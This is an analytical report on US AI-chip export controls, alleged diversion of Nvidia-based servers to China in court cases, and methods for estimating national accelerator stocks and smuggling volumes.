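Nvidia can set conditions only for its own customers, and it can change them. The Chip Security Act would let the US government require checks on any company's advanced AI chips. Its House sponsors include Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

Accounts of the bill disagree on whether it requires location technology. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, reports that the bill mandates location verification and requires chipmakers to report credible information about diversion. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording, possibly from an earlier draft, that requires "mechanisms that implement location verification".

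The committee's version is broader. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks as ways to comply. This version would require verification but let the Commerce Department choose the method.

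The industry's main public objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had reportedly told congressional staff the year before that it would need entirely new technology. Foster disputes this. In an interview on 12 November 2026, he said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could of course do it. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. AI Frontiers also reports that Nvidia has acknowledged that sending limited location data would be technically feasible.

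Another objection is that built-in controls could weaken the chips' security or let outsiders disable them. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, it emphasised that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This was a sensitive point because Chinese regulators had questioned the company about the H20. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. It also argues that the owner would control the location software and could inspect it, whereas a backdoor is hidden. This answers the objection to kill switches better than it answers the claim that users could fake a location, because an owner who controls the software has more opportunity to interfere with it.

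By November 2026 the Senate had included the act and two other bills on chip exports to China in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December, shortly before Huang's Senate hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to enter the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

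Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said before the hearing that she wanted every exported chip to carry a tag showing which country it ended up in. The committee's text would not guarantee that. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears to leave out chips already installed abroad unless they move or change hands. It would also leave out chips that stay in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update could make it possible to locate many GPUs already abroad, but their owners would have to install it.

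If the Commerce Department chose audits instead of software, the results would depend partly on how much notice it gave. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. A data centre that knew the date in advance could prepare what the auditors saw.

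## How the records failed in the diversion prosecutions

Prosecutors in New York allege that smugglers prepared for auditors in 2025 by filling warehouses in South-East Asia with replica servers. The case is one of several criminal cases since early 2025 over diversion, the movement of accelerators to a user or country other than the one declared. These cases are useful tests of commercial records because investigators could compare the paperwork with evidence that sellers don't normally see, such as private messages, bank statements and security-camera footage. Most of what prosecutors have published has not been confirmed by a guilty plea or a court judgment.

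### Singapore: servers sent on to Malaysia

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day, prosecutors charged three men with defrauding server suppliers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) identifies two of them as Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

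The alleged lies were about who would use the servers. Prosecutors say Li told Supermicro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. They say Wei and Woon assured Supermicro in 2024 that nobody but the authorised recipients would get the goods, and defrauded Dell in a similar way. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to convince Dell that Aperia International would be the end user, as Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reported.

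If the charges are right, Dell and Supermicro had Singapore companies on file as the end users of servers that went on to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that declarations to the country's own agencies about the servers' ultimate destination may also have been inaccurate, according to his ministry. If the same people gave the same false information in both, comparing the sellers' files with the customs papers would not have exposed it.

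An anonymous tip led to the investigation. The minister, Shanmugam, said that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request about the case. The tipster may have worked for one of the companies involved, but Shanmugam did not credit any supplier's routine checks with prompting the investigation.

Investigators then looked for evidence outside the sellers' files. Chua reports that they seized 42 phones and computers and asked banks for statements to trace the money. Prosecutors also accused Li of obtaining access to a bank account to make and receive transfers for his company. They told the court that Li and his wife were closely associated with a nominee shareholder of a company in the case. A nominee holds shares on another person's behalf, so a distributor checking that company's registration papers might have found only the nominee's name.

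The case involves transactions worth US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, but that figure does not establish how many accelerators were involved. Shanmugam had no precise number of servers when a reporter asked him. We can roughly estimate the number from the price of a newer product, Nvidia's B300 server, which sells for around $1 million in China, close to double the American price, according to TNW (2026). If the American price is about $550,000, $390 million would buy about 700 servers, or 5,600 accelerators at eight per server. The real number may be higher because the older servers in the Singapore case were probably cheaper, or lower if some of the money paid for other equipment.

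Singapore asked Malaysia where the servers went after arriving there. We don't know what Malaysia found. When Free Malaysia Today reported on Lim's charge more than a year later, it still relied on Shanmugam's original statement that Malaysia might not have been the final destination. Anyone compiling an inventory of Malaysia's accelerators would therefore have evidence that these servers were imported, but no good basis for including them or leaving them out.

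Lim's charge is the latest reported development in the case. The report describes Wei and Woon as charged, not convicted, so the claims about what they told Dell and Supermicro are still allegations.

### Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston

American prosecutors have described false records at other points in the chain. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises five federal cases with 14 defendants. It reports guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it links only one outcome to a particular case, a guilty plea in the Supermicro prosecution. The details of the Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston cases below are therefore best treated as allegations.

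In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors connect shipments labelled for Singapore or Malaysia to smuggling into China. The paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time, so US officials would have had no licence application to examine. The delivery address could even have been accurate, if the goods went to Singapore or Malaysia before continuing to China.

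The November 2026 rule would require a licence for most such shipments, but officials could still approve an application that contained a false name.

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought GPUs bound for China and had never completed a property deal. A registration certificate could have confirmed that the company existed, but a seller who asked what it did might have wondered why an estate agent needed data-centre GPUs. A smuggler could avoid that question by choosing a more plausible name, so the case is weak evidence that sellers can spot front companies in general.

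In the Houston case, prosecutors say that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied labels with the name SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. If the shipping papers also used that name, a customs officer who opened a crate would have seen labels that matched the declaration, and a later search of customs data for Nvidia products would have missed the shipment.

Relabelling would not change Nvidia's sales records, which could correctly list the first buyer and the serial numbers. But if the workers had also removed the serial numbers from the hardware, an officer who found it later might be unable to look it up. The officer would have to identify it another way, such as by switching it on and reading its identity with Nvidia's software.

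The EconoTimes summary does not explain how investigators discovered any of these three schemes, so we can't conclude from it that ordinary checks of invoices, company names or labels exposed them.

### Supermicro's $2.5 billion customer

The largest of these cases became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three were associated with the company. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

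A South-East Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Its purchase orders and supporting documents presented it as the end user. Prosecutors say that the real customers were in China, and that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to get the orders approved inside Supermicro.

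Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, which then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in South-East Asia. Prosecutors allege that a logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and that Company-1 sent them to China. Supermicro's invoice and delivery record could have been accurate up to the delivery to Company-1, because the alleged lies were about what would happen to the servers afterward.

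Company-1's orders grew quickly. Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, accounting for $99.7 million of its revenue, according to the indictment as reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). Supermicro's fiscal year ends in June, so most of the $2.5 billion in sales must have come in the following 18 months. In early 2025, Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive to hurry orders through before 13 May, shortly before a worldwide US licensing rule was due to take effect. The Justice Department says that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

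Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's purchases were increasing, put some shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for the servers.

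An employee who wants a sale to go through can help make a false lease convincing. A compliance officer could have checked the lease with the building's owner, as long as the people under investigation had not also supplied the owner's contact details.

The audits allegedly failed for similar reasons. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to conduct one that began in late 2024. Supermicro then planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025, but by then, according to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China.

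#### The count of 2,107 servers

Prosecutors say Sun and Chang staged dummy servers (non-working replicas) in Company-1's warehouses to prepare for the August audit. Gerut reports that Sun expected to need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Supermicro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

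Afterwards, Sun allegedly texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded this number. If the team's worker was absent for some or all of the count, someone else must have supplied at least part of the figure, and the audit report may have presented the buyer's own number as an inspection result.

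The accounts also differ on how many dummies there were. Gerut describes hundreds at the August audit, while the U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands without saying how many were used there. If there were only hundreds, the count of 2,107 must have included something else, such as real servers, empty boxes or the same dummies counted more than once.

The count could have distorted a national inventory. If each of the 2,107 supposed servers had contained eight accelerators, an official who relied on the audit would have added 16,856 accelerators to the country's total. According to prosecutors, the real machines were in China, so a count for China based on declared imports would have missed them.

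An audit count also has to be compared with the number of servers expected. At roughly $550,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,500 servers, more than twice the 2,107 counted in the audit. This does not prove that any were missing in August, because the price is uncertain, Company-1 may have bought other equipment, and the audit may have covered only some of its orders. But Supermicro could have used its own invoices and serial numbers to calculate exactly how many servers should have been in the three warehouses. Prosecutors' public account does not include that number, so an outsider cannot tell whether the audit's count matched it.

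#### Moving the serial numbers

In December 2025 a BIS officer went to inspect Company-1's purchases. The day before, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The U.S. Department of Justice says they put stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Some of the dummies had already appeared at the August audit.

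This kind of deception would defeat a check that matched stickers to a list. Supermicro's list of the serial numbers it had sold to Company-1 could have been correct, and the inspector could have found every number on the list. It is unclear where the stickers came from. The brokers may have needed new ones because the December inspection covered different orders from the August audit.

The boxes could also have made the scene more believable. New servers often stay packed for a while, so an inspector might not have been surprised to find them boxed in a warehouse. But a replica that doesn't work would have failed a simple test in which the inspector picked a few boxes, powered on the machines and checked which GPUs they reported.

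The indictment also accuses Sun of misleading the officer in person. He allegedly called himself "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers. If so, the officer got both the physical evidence and the explanation for it from the same broker.

We don't know what first led investigators to Company-1. The Justice Department cites the camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages as evidence, but does not say in its announcement whether either prompted the investigation. The BIS visit may have been a response to existing suspicion.

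#### What the guilty plea establishes

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, and a court filing revealed the plea the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Indian Express article of the same title lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

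The plea makes the prosecutors' general account much more credible, because one of those accused of staging the dummies has admitted taking part in a conspiracy. It does not establish every detail in the indictment, such as the number of dummies or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang is in Taiwan and still at large.

In a letter to stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) described itself as a victim of schemes that deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team. Its independent directors, with help from outside lawyers and forensic accountants, later reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. Fortune (2026) reports that the directors found no evidence that management had known about the alleged smuggling or that Supermicro had sold restricted products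 to banned companies or individuals.

These findings are compatible with the indictment if "management" excludes Liaw, who was a senior executive. Company-1 could also have been a permitted customer that passed servers to prohibited ones. The directors' review is less informative about Supermicro's remaining customers, because it examined only some of them and the company has not published the selection criteria.

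In an earlier, smaller case, Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine. Gerut describes six exports through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. In a parallel civil case, BIS accused Supermicro of falsely declaring that the goods didn't need a licence, and the company settled for $125,400. None of its founders faced charges. The earlier case did not involve AI accelerators, but Supermicro itself pleaded guilty, whereas in the current case it says it was deceived.

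### Taiwan: the inspection of 130 servers

Taiwanese prosecutors allege that employees of both Nvidia and Supermicro helped a buyer pass an inspection. On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted nine people over a sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Eight of them, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Supermicro's, face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, according to Liberty Times. Prosecutors charged the ninth in a related case over money allegedly taken from a distributor.

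The sale should have faced unusually strict checks. Focus Taiwan explains that a buyer had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, provide documents about the end user and intended use, and agree not to resell the servers. Nvidia and Supermicro both had to verify the documents. For orders of more than eight servers, their sales and technical staff also had to inspect the site. (Some reports give the threshold as eight or more, but 130 was well above either.)

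Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trading company, got onto the whitelist and declared that it would use the servers in Taiwan. But prosecutors say two people from the company had planned since February 2025 to resell them for profit, and later found a buyer and planned to export the servers in July. How Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist has not been disclosed. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that the order went through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, and that this limited what Supermicro could examine about Flying Tiger.

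The servers were supposed to go to a data centre run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and network bandwidth for 130 of them. Flying Tiger had not leased enough space there either. Instead of a lease, its representatives allegedly showed a price quotation, which could prove only that someone had asked about space.

Some of the inspectors were apparently honest. Prosecutors say that a defendant named Chang, apparently the Nvidia employee, and one of the accused Supermicro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and hid the shortage of leased space, TNW reports. Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale. Having a second company at an inspection adds little protection if people from both companies are helping the buyer.

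Supermicro delivered the servers in batches of two, 64 and 64. Prosecutors allege that 74 reached China, which would be 592 accelerators at eight per server. According to Tom's Hardware, an export permit was demanded for the other 56. That demand may have kept them in Taiwan, but it is unclear whether it also prompted the investigation.

The possible profits help explain why the defendants might have taken such risks. If a server bought for about $550,000 in the United States sold for $1 million in China, 74 of them would bring in roughly $33 million more than they cost, before bribes, shipping and other expenses. That difference could easily pay for a convincing lease or help from an employee.

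The Taiwanese charges are also unproven. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to help resolve the allegations, according to PBS. If the prosecutors are right, Nvidia's and Supermicro's files recorded a whitelisted buyer, a declared end user and a completed site inspection for servers that left the country anyway.

### How the false records came to light

For each case, the table lists the alleged false record, the party that relied on it and the source of discovery. Sun's guilty plea supports the New York allegations against him, but the details in the table are not court findings.

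| Case | Alleged false record | Party deceived | Source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | End-user statements and possibly customs declarations | Dell, Supermicro and possibly Singapore's authorities | Anonymous tip |
| Los Angeles | Shipping papers for Singapore or Malaysia | Probably US export officials | Unclear |
| Tampa | A real-estate company as the buyer | Unclear; the seller may or may not have known | Unclear |
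| Houston | SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia products | Probably customs officials | Unclear |
| New York (Supermicro) | End-user documents, leases, the August 2025 count and serial-number stickers | Supermicro's compliance team; the brokers also tried to deceive BIS | Initial source unclear; messages and camera footage provided evidence |
| Taiwan | End-user declaration and report of a completed site inspection | Nvidia and Supermicro, although some of their employees allegedly took part | Unclear; a permit demand affected the last 56 servers |

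No seller in these accounts is reported to have discovered the diversion by comparing its own sales records with later records of the same machines. Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1, but according to the indictment, their holds and audits failed to stop the shipments.

US authorities have also used evidence that sellers don't control. They reportedly hid trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. According to Tom's Hardware, people who spoke to Reuters had seen images or videos of smugglers removing trackers, some as large as smartphones, from Dell and Supermicro servers. A tracker could follow a shipment even if all its documents were false. But investigators reportedly chose those shipments because they already suspected them, so the results would be of little use for understanding ordinary sales.

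The prosecutions are not a fair sample of diversion either. Suppose investigators have found ten diverted orders. If they detect half of all diversions, there were 20, but if they detect only one in 20, there were 200. We don't know the detection rate, so we can't work out the total from the number of prosecutions.

Large, complicated schemes are probably easier to detect. The alleged operation at Company-1's warehouses needed about 100 workers, any of whom could have talked, and its organisers exchanged many messages. A small company that bought eight servers honestly and sold them to a Chinese buyer a year later might leave only one private invoice as evidence. The known cases may therefore make diversion look more elaborate than it usually is.

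The cases may also give a misleading picture of particular companies. Supermicro appears in the Singapore, New York and Taiwan cases. It may have had weaker controls than its competitors, but it also sold a great many AI servers, and investigators who found one suspicious Supermicro customer may have looked more closely at others. We can't tell from the cases alone how much each of these factors contributed.

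Successful checks are missing from the sample too. If a distributor refuses an order because the buyer can't prove it has enough power, there is usually no shipment and no prosecution. To judge how well sellers' checks work, we would need to know how many suspicious orders they refused as well as how many false ones they approved.

A single well-documented case can show that people can fake a certain kind of record, but not how often they do. To estimate that, an auditor would have to choose sales at random, including sales to customers nobody suspected, and find out where the machines were.

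## How to calculate a country's stock of accelerators from company records

Before an auditor can tell whether machines are missing, they need to know how many there should be. This number is the book inventory:

book inventory = opening stock + recorded arrivals − recorded departures − recorded retirements

The physical inventory is the number of accelerators that inspectors find. A gap between that number and the stock calculated from company records could come from smuggling or from a clerk entering a shipment twice.

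### The records behind each term

The opening stock is the number of accelerators in the country on the day the calculation starts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest establishing it through self-reporting and physical inspection, or by monitoring chip factories, and then tracking the chips. It is easier to start the count early enough that the opening stock hardly matters. A count that started in January 2022 would leave out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, but each has only about a third of an H100's computing power.

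The best source for arrivals is the server maker's shipping file, because it can combine the delivery address with the serial numbers of the boards in each server. Import entries are a second source, but they seldom include serial numbers. Since November 2026, BIS has also received licence applications and monthly reports for sales to Malaysia and four other countries. If a country makes its own accelerators, its factories' output has to be added to its arrivals.

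Departures are harder to document because the original seller usually has no part in them. The exporting country may have an export declaration or, in Malaysia, a permit. The destination's import records can reveal some undeclared departures. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 71,000 accelerators at the roughly $45,000 that Megaspeed paid for each GB300.

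Smugglers have good reason to hide such a shipment from Malaysian officials, but less reason to hide it from Chinese ones, since reselling these chips is legal in China. However, the difference doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the servers may have had no accelerators, and two customs services can assign the same goods to different countries if the goods travel through a third. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

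Retirements appear in the owner's asset register, sometimes in a recycler's certificate and, for some failed boards, in the manufacturer's warranty files.

### How serial numbers prevent double counting

In the Johor example, adding up the sales of the designer, the server maker and the distributor would give 2,400 accelerators instead of 800.

An auditor can avoid this by making one entry for each accelerator's serial number and adding every later document to that entry. The entry might show that a board left the factory in January, went into a server in February, reached Johor in March and failed the following year. To calculate the stock on a given date, the auditor counts the accelerators whose latest recorded event before that date shows they were in the country and usable. Matching later documents to accelerators requires the server maker's build records, since most of those documents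 give only the server's number.

Without serial numbers, the auditor has to count chips at only one stage of the supply chain. Epoch AI counts them at the designer's sale and then divides the total among owners. This division is easy to get wrong. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had counted some chips owned by the software company Oracle under both "Oracle" and "Other", which had inflated its worldwide total by about 5%, or the equivalent of a million H100s.

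### An invented country

Suppose a country had no accelerators when the count began. Since then, companies have recorded 500,000 arrivals, 60,000 re-exports and 20,000 retirements:

0 + 500,000 − 60,000 − 20,000 = 420,000

Suppose that between 10,000 and 50,000 accelerators left the country without a record and between 0 and 30,000 entered without one. The true stock is the book inventory of 420,000 minus the unrecorded departures plus the unrecorded arrivals. It could be as low as 420,000 − 50,000 + 0 = 370,000 or as high as 420,000 − 10,000 + 30,000 = 440,000.

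This range of 70,000 is seven times the size of a hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators. The extremes are unlikely because both errors would have to take their most unfavourable values at once. If every value within each error's range is equally likely and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that the true stock is between about 381,000 and 429,000. This narrower range is still nearly five times the size of the cluster.

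To reduce the full range to 10,000, the auditor could narrow the uncertainty about unrecorded departures and unrecorded arrivals to 5,000 each. That is 1% of the country's recorded arrivals, but the errors in the diversion cases were far larger than 1% of the orders involved.

The book inventory's total can also be right by accident. If 20,000 accelerators left the country without a record and 20,000 others arrived without one, the total of 420,000 would still be correct, although the list of machines would be wrong. If the government moved 10,000 declared accelerators to a secret building within the country, the national total would not change, and an auditor could detect the move only by counting each site separately.

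### Converting a mixed stock into H100-equivalents

A country with old accelerators can compute much less than one with the same number of new ones, so analysts often convert each stock into H100-equivalents (H100e) to compare them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

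The table applies this to one possible mix of chips for the invented country. The A100 and B200 ratios are approximate and come from Epoch AI's conversions of smuggled chips.

| Model | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100,000 | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| H100 | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| B200 | 120,000 | 2.5 | 300,000 |
| All | 420,000 | | 532,000 |

If a clerk recorded 50,000 of the B200s as H100s, the recorded total of computing power would fall by 75,000 H100e, or 14%, to 457,000. A check of the number of chips alone would miss the error, because that number would still be correct. How much a hidden cluster matters also depends on the type of chip, since 10,000 A100s are equivalent to 3,200 H100s and 10,000 B200s to 25,000.

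Even when records give the correct model name, a chip's computing power can be uncertain. The 2026 BIS threshold for renting out computing power is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 B200s, which implies that a B200 has the power of about 2.3 H100s, not 2.5. The ratios probably differ because Nvidia also sells the B200 as part of a combined product, the GB200, which Epoch AI says has a 10% higher rating per GPU. For 120,000 chips, the choice of ratio changes the total by roughly 25,000 H100 equivalents.

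H100e also leaves out a chip's memory and how fast it communicates with other chips. Both can matter more than arithmetic speed when a company is running a finished AI model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Both figures describe the same hardware, so two governments using different measures could honestly disagree about how fast a stock was growing. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* likewise warns that a single total only partly describes China's compute. An inventory should therefore list how many chips of each model there are, so that anyone can recalculate the total with another measure.

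### Estimates of worldwide sales

Nobody outside the companies has a list of serial numbers, so Epoch AI estimates most sales from financial reports. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue from computing products and splits it among chip models based on the company's comments to investors. It then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to H100s and H200s sold outside China. That revenue represents 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The 800,000 difference is nearly twice the invented country's stock.

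Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, both excluding China. For Blackwell, he was counting pieces of silicon, and each GPU has two, so the second figure means 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

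The model's total of 6.84 million is about 2% below Huang's 7 million. The totals are this close partly by luck, because the model was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, and these errors partly cancel out. If we count each Blackwell GPU as 2.5 H100 equivalents, the model underestimates total computing power by about 7%. Huang's numbers also look rounded, which may explain some of the difference.

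Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI is less confident about the other companies, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. When the database launched in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e.

### From worldwide sales to one country

Dividing this total among countries is harder than calculating it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a companion database that assigns the chips to companies. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power. All five have their headquarters in the United States but also have data centres abroad, and Epoch AI does not try to establish where their chips are.

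In October 2026 it released another database, which estimates each country's share from customs records and domestic production figures. It found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The database comes closest to a set of national inventories, but it has the same weaknesses as the customs records it uses.

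The result also depends on when each chip is counted. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the designer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker in Taiwan. The machine might not reach its final country for months. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or roughly 26% every three months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, a three-month delay between delivery and installation would make a count based on designers' deliveries exceed the installed stock by about 26%.

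### How many accelerators have been retired

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It argues that retirements have little effect because most chips are too new to have worn out. It assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, although it acknowledges that the exact figures are controversial.

Simple arithmetic supports this for the world as a whole. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old make up 1/2.5³, or about 6%, of all chips ever sold, and chips more than six years old make up about 0.4%. In the invented country, if the 500,000 chips arrived at a rate that grew equally fast, about 32,000 would have retired if chips lasted three years, but only about 2,000 if they lasted six. The 20,000 recorded retirements are plausible, but the uncertainty is again more chips than a hidden cluster would contain.

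The argument is much weaker for a country whose imports have stopped growing. If it imported 100,000 accelerators a year for five years and each lasted three years, only 300,000 of the 500,000 would still be in use. An estimate that ignored retirements would be two-thirds too high.

An auditor needs records of what happened to each accelerator. Failure rates cannot replace them, because a failed accelerator is often repaired and put back into use. Owners also scrap working accelerators when newer ones do the same work with less electricity, and they may sell old ones to someone who will run them for several more years.

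### Estimates of smuggling into China

Smuggled chips enter one country unrecorded and usually leave another unrecorded too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Combining several kinds of evidence, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

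Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) developed this approach further. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate for the number of chips is 466,000. It reached these figures by combining two calculations.

One calculation starts with diversion, the removal of chips from the legitimate supply chain. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. If 200,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. Its central assumption of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion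 and corporate fraud, because there is no direct evidence for chips. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts with resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an amount for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

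The medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and both ranges are very wide. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two calculations narrows the final range. If reporters exaggerated the same large cases in both sets of evidence, averaging would not cancel that error, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published range suggests.

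Megaspeed shows how much of an estimate can depend on one case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia's staff found about 86,000 in an audit. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100 equivalents, or 39% of the total in its list of cases, although its model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. These may well be the same chips that other reports describe as missing from Nvidia's disclosure to the Commerce Department.

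Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Nvidia had also told US officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Removing Megaspeed from the list would reduce the known cases to about 171,000 H100e.

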